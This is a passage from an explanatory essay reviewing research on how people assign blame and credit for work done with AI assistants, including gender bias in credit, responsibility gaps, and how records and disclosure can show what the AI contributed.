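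They still shared responsibility with it. After a crash, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been on, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. When there was no crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower and the assistant's 137 points higher, which left the two roughly level. After a crash, the driver's rating was still 68 points above the assistant's. So the driver shared the credit for a safe outcome about equally with the assistant but kept most of the responsibility for an accident. This asymmetry is milder than Robin's, since the assistant did take some of the blame off the driver.

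In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers replaced the assistant with a warning device that had no AI, and tested only the version with a crash. People did not hold the device more responsible when it was switched on. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points, though the drop was not significant in the main statistical test. The study is therefore stronger evidence that an AI label increases the responsibility people assign to a device than that it reduces the driver's. Because the follow-up had no avoided crash, it can't show whether people would also praise an ordinary warning light.

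People also blame an AI system more when it seems human. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this with scenarios based on real failures, such as a vaccine allocation program that put high-status staff first. In one experiment with 163 participants, some read about a plain AI system and others about one with a name, a height, hobbies and a dog. The human-seeming system got more blame (3.0 against 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7), but its programmers, the company and the government got no less. In another experiment, 101 participants had to divide 100 per cent of the blame among five parties. The AI system's share rose from 5.8 to 10.2 per cent when it seemed human, and the company's fell from 29.5 to 23.2 per cent.

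Joo warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat, but her evidence for this is thin. The company received less blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total, and that result was barely significant in a one-sided test. Her finding that people blame an AI system more when it seems human has more support. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier experiments in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task.

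### Why the results conflict

Experiments differ on whether working with AI raises a person's blame, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring blame as a share of the total. Suppose the manager would rate the analyst's blame for the temperature at 80 out of 100 whoever drafted the table, and would rate a careless colleague's at 60 and the assistant's at 30. The analyst's share of the blame is 57 per cent with the colleague (80 out of 140) and 73 per cent with the assistant (80 out of 110). Her share is 16 points higher with the assistant, a little more than the shift in the bank studies, though the manager blames her equally in both cases. A slider that divides blame between the two can give the same result whether people blame the human more or the AI less. The 7 to 14 points that Nyilasy and colleagues found could reflect either or both.

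People seem readier to shift blame away from the human as the AI makes more of the decisions. Robin's chatbot is a tool, the bank's AI system is a member of a team, and the hacking system acts on its own. In the driving study, though, people assigned some responsibility even to a tool.

Studies also differ in whether the story makes the cause clear. Participants tend to blame the human when the cause is left open, but blame the AI system more when the story says it chose the harmful step. Research on automated cars has also produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

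None of these experiments varied the measure, the AI's role and the clarity of the cause together, so it is unknown how much of the conflict each factor explains. The arithmetic is the most certain factor, because it would produce a gap even if everyone agreed about the analyst.

### When nobody was in control

These experiments show whom people blame, but people may be blaming the wrong party. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks that in some cases there is no right party to blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to act differently. This works well enough for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

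A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

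An obvious reply is that a person who can't predict a machine's output may still control what happens to it. The analyst couldn't have known that the assistant would get the temperature wrong, but she could have checked the table in her draft against the manufacturer's data sheet. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects this solution because hospitals would use the program precisely where they had no expert, and because nobody would need the machine if every machine came with an expert to check it. His objection makes sense for a rural clinic, but it is weak for an office, where checking a table against a data sheet usually takes much less time than drafting it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more broadly that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

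Matthias's footnote becomes more convincing as the AI's share of the work grows. Someone who receives ten thousand lines of generated code a day can't read them all. She may control only whether to use the system, and often her employer decides that for her. Matthias himself now looks beyond users and their employers, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

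### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people find someone to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

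One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up when the plane needed to point down. The cockpit made this mistake hard to notice. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and the stall warning stopped at extreme angles and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus knew the sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

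The pilots did make a fatal mistake, though, and recovering from a stall is a basic part of flying. Almost anyone who errs while using a complicated system could claim to be a crumple zone, so the term is useful only with some independent way of telling how much control the person had. Elish's case studies don't provide one. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the blame went to the manufacturer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software.

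The experiments fit this fairly well. People put extra responsibility on the human when the bank's investigation left the cause open, and much less when they knew that the AI system had chosen the crime. Moral crumple zones may therefore be most likely soon after an accident, when managers and journalists know that a person was involved but don't yet know what the system did. Blame can also move to the nearest person because the AI system can't be held responsible. Mock jurors who learned that it could not legally bear fault often shifted its share to the user or the victim.

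### The wrong temperature

Like the participants in the bank studies, the analyst's manager will probably know at first that AI was involved but not who got the figure wrong, and will tend to put most of the responsibility on the analyst. Finding out that the assistant drafted the table might reduce this a little, but it should not clear her. She had a duty to check the figure and an easy way to do it, so Porsdam Mann and colleagues would call her negligent, just as they would if she had copied the temperature from a website.

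How negligent she was depends on how long the checking would have taken. If the report contains 300 figures and each takes two minutes to verify, checking them all would take ten hours, and a sensible person might well skip some. But if only 12 are storage temperatures, she could have checked those in 24 minutes, and a wrong storage temperature can obviously ruin food. Skipping them is hard to excuse in a week when she spent two days on the drivers' hours. It would be easier to excuse if the firm had given her three such reports to finish by Friday and told her to rely on the assistant. She would then have signed for figures she had little chance to check, which is close to what Elish describes, and more of the blame would belong to whoever set the deadline.

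The manager can fairly give her partial credit for the depots and most of the blame for the temperature. But the manager can't fairly assume that the assistant did nearly everything when the idea is good and that she was in full control when the figure is wrong. She worked with the same assistant all week, so the manager should base both judgements on the same account of how she worked with it.

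## Checking whether the author's gender changed the judgement

The manager has now judged how much credit the analyst deserves for the depots and how much blame for the temperature. Part of that judgement came from the analyst's gender if the manager would have thought better of a man on the same team who had spent the same week with the same assistant and handed in the same report.

Asking a manager whether the author's gender changed their judgement is a poor way to find out, because people notice little of what influences them. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which every programmer looked at the author's picture while reviewing code, but only 2 per cent said they had. Researchers therefore run vignette experiments in which only the name on the work changes.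 They ran such experiments on human teams long before anyone used AI at work, and the older studies show what to look for in the newer ones.

### Credit when men and women work together

Academic economists often write papers together, so a department deciding whether to give one of them tenure (a permanent post) has to guess who did what. Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, collected the CVs of 613 economists who came up for tenure at leading American departments between 1985 and 2014. Men and women had published similar numbers of papers, but 73 per cent of the men got tenure, compared with 52 per cent of the women.

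Men and women who wrote most of their papers alone had similar chances of tenure, given papers of similar quality. But each additional co-authored paper was associated with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in a man's probability of tenure and 4.7 points in a woman's. This gap was much smaller for women who wrote with other women. Sarsons and colleagues estimate that the co-authorship gap accounts for about 40 per cent of the overall gender gap in tenure.

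CVs don't record who did the work, so perhaps the women really had contributed less to papers they wrote with men. The researchers found little evidence of this. For example, women who started their careers slowly were no more likely to team up with men. But some of these checks are imprecise, and when the researchers controlled for the standing of each person's co-authors, the gap was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. They therefore ran two experiments in which they knew exactly what each person had contributed.

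In one experiment, people recruited online took two short quizzes in either mathematics or grammar. Then 506 others predicted how a man and a woman would each score on the second quiz, and earned money for correct predictions. Some saw each person's score on the first quiz. Others saw only the two scores added together, such as 7 out of 10 for a man who got 3 out of 5 and a woman who got 4 out of 5. Because everyone took the quizzes alone, no one could have benefited from a partner's work.

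Predictors who saw separate mathematics scores did not expect significantly different results from men and women. Those who saw only the pair's total expected the woman to score 0.24 points lower than the man. This guess was reasonable on average, since women had scored 2.51 and men 2.72 on the first quiz, but it was unfair to any woman who had earned most of her pair's points. In grammar, where women had done better (2.41 against 2.17), predictors who saw only the total did not expect women to score significantly higher. When the researchers also showed them the averages for men and women, the predictors overcorrected and expected women to score 0.84 points higher, more than three times the difference on the first quiz.

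The other experiment used 479 professional recruiters. Each picked candidates for a task and earned more if those candidates had scored well. Recruiters who saw individual scores ignored gender. Among those who saw only a pair's total score, female and male recruiters leaned in opposite directions. Female recruiters would pick the woman from a strong mixed pair about 57 per cent of the time. Male recruiters would pick her about 43 per cent of the time in a vocabulary task and showed no clear preference in a number task. Averaged over all recruiters, gender made no significant difference, so an average can hide opposing biases. Most of the effect came from the recruiters' own beliefs about whether men or women were better at the task.

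### How expectations fill the gap

Heilman and Haynes (2005), in *No Credit Where Credit Is Due*, explain this pattern with what they call attributional rationalisation. An observer sees an excellent result from a man and a woman in work that people associate with men, and expects the woman to be less good at it. The result contradicts that expectation only if she was responsible for it, and the observer can't see whether she was. So the observer can accept that the work is excellent, assume that the man did most of it, and keep the same expectation of the woman.

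If this is right, the gap should disappear whenever observers can see who did what. Heilman and Haynes tested this with students at New York University, who read about a man and a woman building an investment portfolio together. The result was always excellent. The students rated the competence of one of the two on a 9-point scale. When the feedback form described that person's own performance, they rated the man 8.1 and the woman 8.2. When a form with identical scores described the pair's performance, they rated the man 7.3 and the woman 5.6.

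In a follow-up, the pair drew up a budget for a company opening in New York and California. When each had studied the tax laws of one state, so that both must have contributed, students rated them about equally competent (7.1 for the man and 7.4 for the woman). When both had studied both states, so that either could have done the work alone, students rated the man 8.1 and the woman 6.7. Students who knew nothing about how the pair had divided the work also rated the woman lower, so they seem to have doubted her contribution by default. In a third study, clear evidence of the woman's past success in similar work also removed the gap.

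These were small studies of undergraduates, with 15 people per group in the first, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred when the researchers changed the task and how they removed the doubt. It may not cover every kind of team, though. Decker and Hekman (2026) found that men gain a pay advantage from working in groups of their own gender but women do not, so all-women groups face a penalty even with no man to take the credit.

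Credit in science shows a smaller gap of the same kind. *Dissecting the Gender Divide* (Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano, 2025) compared the people named as authors with those thanked in the acknowledgements of 19,885 papers from PLOS journals. About 70 per cent of the men who helped with investigation and analysis were authors, compared with 65 per cent of the women. Among men and women who had worked with each other, the figures were closer, at 88 and 86 per cent.

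Part of the 5-point gap may reflect real differences in contribution. The researchers inferred what people had done from words in the acknowledgements such as "help" and "assistance", which could describe anything from an afternoon's work to a year of experiments. Status also mattered, sometimes more than gender. When a highly cited woman worked with a little-cited man, she was more likely than he was to be an author.

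Some of the gap may come from how contributors describe their own work. Haynes and Heilman (2013), in *It Had to Be You (Not Me)!*, found that women tend to undervalue their part in a successful joint task. In an online experiment by Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023), men and women overestimated their share of teamwork equally when they had reason to be truthful, but men exaggerated more when they could gain by it. A manager who relies on a man's and a woman's own accounts of their joint work may therefore give the woman too little credit.

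### When the partner is an AI system

The analyst's manager has the same difficulty as the tenure committee, because the manager cannot see how much of the report came from her. Suppose the manager divides credit in proportion to how able each contributor seems, and rates the assistant at 60. A man rated at 40 gets 40 per cent of the credit (40 out of 100), while a woman rated at 32 gets 35 per cent (32 out of 92). The difference comes entirely from the manager's expectation about the person, since the assistant's rating is the same in both cases.

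But the effect could be weaker when the partner is an AI system. In a mixed pair, the man is an obvious recipient of the credit that the woman loses. People seem more reluctant to credit software, as the IBM survey suggested, which could leave more credit for its user, man or woman. Only experiments can show which tendency is stronger.

The study most often cited as evidence of a gender gap took place inside a large technology company. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) describe how 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI help. The researchers also varied whether that engineer was described as a man or a woman. They were looking for a competence penalty, a drop in a worker's rated ability when observers believe the worker used AI.

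Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that engineers who had supposedly used AI got an average competence rating of 6.18 on an 11-point scale, against 6.80 for the others. The drop was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. Combined with the overall average for each gender, and assuming groups of equal size, these figures imply the following ratings.

| Supposed author of the code | Without AI | With AI | Drop |
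|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 |
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 |
| Gap between them | 0.35 | 0.77 | |

The reviewers rated the code about equally good whether or not they thought AI had helped (6.90 and 7.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance). But they judged the engineer differently, as Heilman and Haynes would predict.

Reviewers also estimated how much of the AI-assisted code was the engineer's own work, crediting women with 35 per cent and men with 40 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1 per cent of the time. This result is the closest parallel to the tenure study, since it concerns shares of credit for identical joint work. It explains only part of the difference in competence ratings, because women were still rated lower than men after the researchers allowed for it.

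### Whether 0.83 is reliably more than 0.41

The estimated drop for women is twice the drop for men, but the comparison between the two estimates is less certain than either one. Çıtak reports no test of the difference between the drops, but the published figures are enough for a rough one.

The ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, since the overall drop of 0.62 points corresponds to an effect size d of 0.31. Each combination of gender and AI use had about 256 reviewers, so each average rating has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 2 divided by the square root of 256, or 0.125. The difference between the two drops, 0.42 points, involves four of these averages, which doubles the standard error to 0.25. The difference is therefore about 1.7 times its standard error.

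Researchers normally want a ratio of about 2 before they rule out chance. At 1.7, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9 per cent of the time. Plausible values run from slightly below zero to about 0.9 points, so the extra penalty for women could be nothing or as large as the whole penalty for women in the table.

Overall, reviewers in the experiment clearly rated people lower for using AI (a ratio of about 5) and rated women lower than men (6.21 against 6.77, a ratio of about 4.5). It is less clear that the two effects make each other worse.

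Men were penalized too. Their drop of 0.41 points is about 2.3 times its standard error, which makes it hard to dismiss as chance. This conflicts with what Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, told Canadian HR Reporter in *'Competence penalty'*, that a male engineer who uses AI "doesn't get penalized for that".

Engineers who had never used the company's AI tool rated AI users 0.90 points lower, while those who had used it made no significant distinction. Men who had not used the tool marked women who had supposedly used it down the most, by 1.79 points. That figure comes from a small group, because the 513 male reviewers were split four ways and only some of them were non-users. With fewer than 130 people in each group, the result suggests which reviewers to watch but is not a reliable estimate of how large their bias is.

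Expecting a penalty may also affect who uses AI at all. After a year, 43 per cent of the company's male engineers and 31 per cent of its female engineers had tried the tool. In a survey of 919 engineers, those who expected their manager to think less of them for using AI were less likely to have used it. Women expected this slightly more than men did, with averages of 1.96 and 1.75 on a 7-point scale. Because the difference was small and most engineers of either gender didn't expect much of a penalty, fear of it probably explains only a small part of the gap in use.

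### A résumé test with half the comparison missing

Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now, ran a simpler test (Fortune, 2026). She used AI to generate two résumés that differed only in the name, Emily Clarke or James Clarke, and gave each to a different group of reviewers, who knew that AI had helped to write it. Emily's reviewers were 22 per cent more likely than James's to question her trustworthiness and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One wrote, "She can't even write a CV herself".

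Every reviewer in this test believed that AI had been involved, so the test can't show whether AI widened the gap between Emily and James. Reviewers might have doubted Emily just as much if they had thought she wrote the résumé herself. The relative figures are also hard to judge without the underlying rates, because "twice as likely" could mean 40 per cent against 20 or 4 against 2. The test used only one pair of names, so the result might partly reflect things people associate with those names other than gender.

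The blog flyingpenguin, in *Forbes Pumps “Women Incompetent” Headline With No Methodology*, objects that Chatoo published no method and that one of her main claims rests on a subgroup of about 45 people. It also points out that her results conflict with those from the technology company. Chatoo found the bias mainly among men who use AI, while Gai and her colleagues found it mainly among men who don't. At most, the résumé test adds a little evidence that people judge a woman who uses AI more harshly than a man who does.

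### Studies that found no difference by gender

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 1,215 participants read about employees who got help from AI, a colleague, or nobody, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. The descriptions varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions, and Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that the penalty appeared regardless of all three.

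*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a doctor's gender did not significantly change the penalty for using AI. The researchers showed 1,030 Americans advertisements for family doctors, which stated either that the doctor used AI for diagnosis and treatment or that the doctor never did. Participants rated the AI users as less competent by roughly half a standard deviation, and were less willing to book an appointment with them or follow their treatment plan. The researchers also varied the doctors' age and race, and neither significantly changed the penalty.

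The doctor's race mattered only in an unplanned analysis that also considered the participant's race. AI use reduced perceived warmth most for White doctors among White and Asian participants, and most for Asian doctors among Black participants. The effect was small and barely significant, and the researchers tested many combinations, so it may well be a fluke.

These studies contradict the result from the technology company less than they seem to. The company's difference of 0.42 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which an experiment with about 256 people per group would detect only about 40 per cent of the time. The study of doctors was about that large. If each participant in Reif's experiment rated one employee, there were only about 200 participants for each combination of gender and type of help. Both studies would be more likely than not to miss an extra penalty for women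 as large as the one suggested by the engineers' ratings, though they are evidence against a much larger one.

In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong and colleagues (2025) had people and language models rate the same news article while varying the author's gender and race and whether the article disclosed AI help. Human raters penalised disclosure by about the same amount regardless of the author's gender or race. The language models favoured women and Black authors when the article disclosed no AI use, but not when it did. Disclosure therefore lowered the models' ratings more for these authors than for others, but only because it removed their advantage. The size of the drop alone doesn't show this, so audits should also report the ratings with and without disclosure.

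Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2025), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, asked people to judge profiles of fictional freelance writers without telling them who had used AI. Participants suspected men more often than women. Men and women did equally well on writing ratings and hiring, but participants marked down the writers they suspected, so gender can affect a career through suspicion even if the penalty for using AI is the same for everyone. For example, if a manager suspects 40 of every 100 reports by men and 30 of every 100 by women, and takes off one point each time, men lose 0.4 points on average and women 0.3.

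Butler and colleagues did not test gender, but their result suggests that the penalty for using AI may shrink as AI use becomes routine. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code under gender-neutral names such as Reese and Pat. The researchers randomly varied whether a piece came with a note that AI had helped, and whether its author was a junior or a principal engineer. Of the reviewers, 98 per cent used AI to write code themselves. The reviewers did not significantly penalise authors for AI use, and the result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one at the other company.

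Reviewers did rate junior authors as less competent than senior ones for identical code, by about 0.18 standard deviations. Disclosing AI use did not change this penalty. Some reviewers may not have noticed the disclosure, since only 28 of the 238 written comments on AI-assisted code mentioned AI. But the study suggests that a bias can remain after the stigma of using AI fades. If gender works like seniority here, wider use of AI would remove the extra penalty for women who use it but leave the ordinary gap between men and women in place.

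| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome | Result by gender or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | Same code, author's gender and AI use varied | 1,026 engineers | Competence | Drop of 0.83 for women and 0.41 for men; the difference may be chance |
| Chatoo, in Fortune | Same AI-made résumé under two names | No method published | Doubts about trust and ability | More doubts about the woman; no comparison without AI |
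| Reif and colleagues | Described employees with AI, human or no help | 1,215 people | Competence, laziness, diligence | Same penalty for men and women |
| Reis and colleagues | Doctors' advertisements, AI use and demographics varied | 1,030 American adults | Competence, warmth, willingness to book | No significant difference by gender, age or race |
| Cheong and colleagues | Same article, disclosure and demographics varied | 1,970 people, plus language models | Writing quality | None among people; language models stopped favouring women and Black authors after disclosure |
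| Kadoma and colleagues | Profiles of fictional freelance writers | Three online experiments | Suspicion, quality, hiring | Men suspected more often; no gap in ratings or hiring |
| Butler and colleagues | Same code, author's seniority and AI use varied | 447 engineers | Competence, code quality | No AI penalty; lower ratings for juniors |

Together, the experiments give good evidence that many people mark down AI users, and some evidence that they give women less credit than men for joint work with AI. The claim that women are marked down more than men for using AI rests mainly on one experiment, and on a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

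### How to audit raters

The consulting firm can run its own version of these experiments. It could take four past reports of similar difficulty and remove anything that identifies their authors. Each report then gets a cover page with a woman's or a man's name and a statement that the author did or did not use AI. The cover page includes this statement even when the author did not use AI, because managers might otherwise guess. Each manager rates all four reports in random order, and the firm rotates the cover pages so that every report appears equally often in every version.

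| Manager | Depot report | Staffing report | Pricing report | Warehouse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman, AI | Woman, no AI | Man, AI | Man, no AI |
| B | Woman, no AI | Man, AI | Man, no AI | Woman, AI |
| C | Man, AI | Man, no AI | Woman, AI | Woman, no AI |
| D | Man, no AI | Woman, AI | Woman, no AI | Man, AI |

The rotation stops differences in quality between reports from affecting the comparison. A manager's strictness doesn't affect it either, because a strict manager is equally strict with all four versions. The firm should use several names for each gender, so that the result doesn't depend on people's associations with one name. It should ask separately about the report's quality, the author's ability and the author's share of the work, because the engineers marked down the author but not the code. It should also analyse the judgements of male and female managers separately,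 in case their biases cancel out, as the recruiters' did.

Managers who see both the names and the AI statements change from one report to the next may guess the study's purpose and try to appear fair. Reis and colleagues avoided this by keeping the doctor's gender and AI use the same in all the advertisements each participant saw. This design is more natural but needs many more participants.

Suppose the results match those of the engineers, and the firm wants to know whether using AI lowers women's ratings more than men's. The drop for women minus the drop for men is 0.42 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the firm needs a standard error of about 0.42 / 2.8, or 0.15. The standard error is twice the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of ratings per version. With a standard deviation of 2, the firm needs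 (4 / 0.15)², or about 700, ratings per version.

If each person rates one report, that means about 2,800 people. Detecting the overall AI penalty of 0.62 points would take about 330. Comparing two drops takes many more people than measuring one, because all four averages contribute error and the difference between the drops is usually smaller than either drop. If the true difference between the drops for men and women were half as large, the firm would need four times as many people.

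The rotating design needs about 700 managers, because each supplies a rating for every version. If half the variation in ratings comes from some managers being stricter than others, it might need only about half as many, since comparing each manager's own ratings removes that variation. Few firms have even 350 managers. With 40, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the audit would reliably detect only an extra penalty of about 1.8 points or more. If such an audit finds nothing, the firm can't conclude that its managers are fair. Several firms could run the same test and pool their results.

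Comparing the ratings that men and women actually received, instead of running an experiment, mixes bias with real differences in the work. In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) had ChatGPT score 89,744 journal articles with the authors' names withheld, and papers whose first author was a man still scored slightly higher in most fields. The model couldn't have reacted to the names, so the difference probably came from something else, such as topic or method.

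Records are still useful alongside an audit, because comparing the two indicates how much of a gap comes from bias. Butler and colleagues compared their result with two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers met much less resistance than junior ones. They estimate that bias in judging identical code could account for about a third of that difference, though they call this an order-of-magnitude figure.

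An audit on paper can also miss bias that arises in person. In *Decoding Gender Bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) analysed 60,000 practice video interviews for software engineers. Interviewers rated women's code and problem solving 12 per cent of a standard deviation lower than men's, and the researchers emphasise the role of personal interaction. The analyst's manager has sat in meetings with her and may have formed expectations that a name on a cover page would not trigger.

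### What one manager can do

A manager judging one report can't run an audit. Diehl, writing in LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that they "flip it to test it", which here means asking whether they would react the same way if the report came from a man. This is easy to do, but it relies on managers noticing their own bias, which people are bad at. It may work better with particular phrases than with overall impressions, because swapping the pronoun in "She just used AI for that" is easier than testing a vague feeling that the report is a little thin.

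Finding out who did what is probably more effective. In the studies by Heilman and Haynes, the gap closed when observers could see what the woman had contributed, without anyone trying to change their opinion of women. The recruiters and quiz predictors also stopped favouring either gender when they saw individual scores. If the manager learns how the analyst chose and tested the depot idea, the manager has much less to guess, so expectations about women can affect the answer less.

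## Establishing what the AI did from records and disclosure

The analyst's manager can find out how she worked by asking her or by looking at the records from that week. The finished report is a poor guide. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes one student who types every word of an essay but takes its thesis from an AI system, and another who sets every goal and uses the system as a typist. The first student's essay looks more human, even though its main idea came from the AI.

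Process records are evidence of how someone made a work. Each kind leaves some questions unanswered, and people without records often have nothing to hide.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Cost in privacy and effort | Who is least likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved drafts | How the text changed and what the writer cut | Where a passage came from | Little effort, but drafts expose mistakes and abandoned ideas | People who keep overwriting one file |
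| Version history or keystroke log | When text appeared, and whether someone typed or pasted it | Whether the writer retyped an AI's answer, or pasted in her own notes | No effort in an online editor, but keystroke logs are intrusive | People who write on paper or offline |
| Prompts and replies | What the person asked for and what the AI supplied | Work done outside the chat, and other chats | Slow to read, and may contain clients' data | People who use private accounts or delete chats, and anyone who used no AI |
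| Labels on code changes | That a particular tool took part | Which lines it wrote and who checked them | Almost no effort, but the label is lasting and often public | People who copy code from a chat window |
| The author's statement | What the author admits | Whether it is accurate and complete | Minutes to write, but it can cost trust | People who fear a penalty or have forgotten |

### What the records show about the analyst

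Suppose the report's version history shows that the temperature table was pasted in all at once and that later edits changed only the column widths. This is good evidence that the analyst never corrected a figure, but it doesn't show that the assistant drafted the table, because a table pasted from a colleague's spreadsheet would leave the same record.

Keystroke logs are more detailed, and *IRIS* (2026) describes software that turns them into a history that writers can browse and reflect on. But raw keystrokes can reveal personal information. *ScholaWrite* (2025), a collection of such recordings from academic writing, let only the research team see the raw data. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) cites a study of a programming course that required keystroke logging. Most students viewed the logging positively, a few found it invasive, and the main harm was anxiety. Other researchers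 then let students delete parts of their history. This protects privacy but weakens the log as evidence, since nobody can tell what a gap contained.

The chat log would show the nine suggestions and the table, but not the two days the analyst spent on the drivers' hours, probably in a spreadsheet, so a manager who reads only the chat will underestimate her contribution. Someone who used no AI is in a worse position because they have no chat to show, just like someone who deleted theirs.

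Some products remove evidence of what the AI did. For *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (2025), He and Do interviewed 12 people who work on AI products for businesses. Two had designed tools that colour the table entries an AI system filled in and remove the colour once a user reviews or revises the entry. Even if that review was careless, the next reader sees no mark showing that an AI filled in the entry.

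Programmers save their changes to shared code in units called commits, each with an author's name and a message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) classifies the traces that AI tools leave in commits. Some agents commit under their own account. Others leave a phrase in the message, and the researchers found 385,668 commits containing "Generated by Replit". The tool Aider adds a suffix to the human author's name. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) warns that explicitly labelled code is probably only a fraction of all AI-assisted code. Even accurate labels can lack useful detail. Claude Code adds a co-author line to the commit, but The Next Web points out that this doesn't identify which lines of code it wrote or how far the programmer shaped them. The coding platform OpenHands marks the individual lines that AI wrote, so reviewers know which ones to examine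 closely.

### Statements by the author

According to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit is a questionnaire that asks how much work the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. It then generates a short or long standard statement, similar to a Creative Commons licence. The toolkit relies on users to answer honestly and doesn't try to infer anything from the work itself.

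Asking how much work each side did is the weakest part of disclosure. One of the people He and Do interviewed gave the example of making all the connections between ideas himself and having AI write them up, so that "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine". *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research done with AI, gives no overall "AI share" because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and the author's final acceptance have no common measure. It turns the record of a finished collaboration into a short report that gives, for each contribution, the decisive quotation, what the human did, what the AI did, and what the AI could have done better. The human decides beforehand how much private discussion may appear in the report.

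A statement based on a record is also more reliable than one based on memory. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people who returned a week after a task often misremembered whether an idea or a text was their own or the AI's. They did worst when they had used AI for only part of the work, as the analyst did, and they tended to be overconfident. She should therefore write her statement as she works.

A good form also helps people describe their AI use more fully. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, had 31 academic authors write a statement about their AI use with and without a structured form. Statements written with the form were 127 characters longer on average and covered more of the expected details, and authors were no less comfortable with them. This is evidence that the form makes statements more complete, but not that it makes them more accurate.

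When disclosing AI use is likely to hurt the author, a manager can give much more weight to an admission that AI drafted a table than to an assurance that AI did nothing else. Few people would invent the admission, whereas the assurance is easy to write and benefits the author.

### Influence that no log separates

Even a complete and honest record may not show who contributed what. Ye calls this problem "contribution dissolution". An AI system's suggestions and questions can shape a person's goals, constraints and intermediate judgements, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

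Suppose the assistant's suggestions make the analyst realise that shared deliveries could lengthen some drivers' shifts, so she types a new rule that no shift may exceed nine hours. The log records the suggestions and the rule, but not whether she would have thought of the rule without them.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues built a tool called CoTrace to study how users and AI systems shape the goal of a conversation. A language model breaks the goal into small, checkable requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a plan for a day in New York. It then labels which messages created each requirement and which indirectly prompted it. In 638 real conversations, the AI systems did nearly all the work of carrying out the goals but only 11 to 26 per cent of the work of shaping them. Their share of the shaping was larger for small requirements than for the overall direction. Many requirements that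 users typed were reactions to something the AI had done, usually a draft or other output.

People can underestimate how much of the work an AI did. Ten participants planned a trip with a language model, then used a tool to review the conversation. Afterwards they rated their own share of the execution 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. The group was small and the scores shown on the screen may have swayed them, but the result suggests that people can overstate their own contribution even when they describe it honestly.

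In the same paper, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed two students' conversations with an AI system. They largely agreed about how the students had used it, but the record alone did not settle one student's assignment mark, which one teaching assistant set at 0 and the other left at 100.

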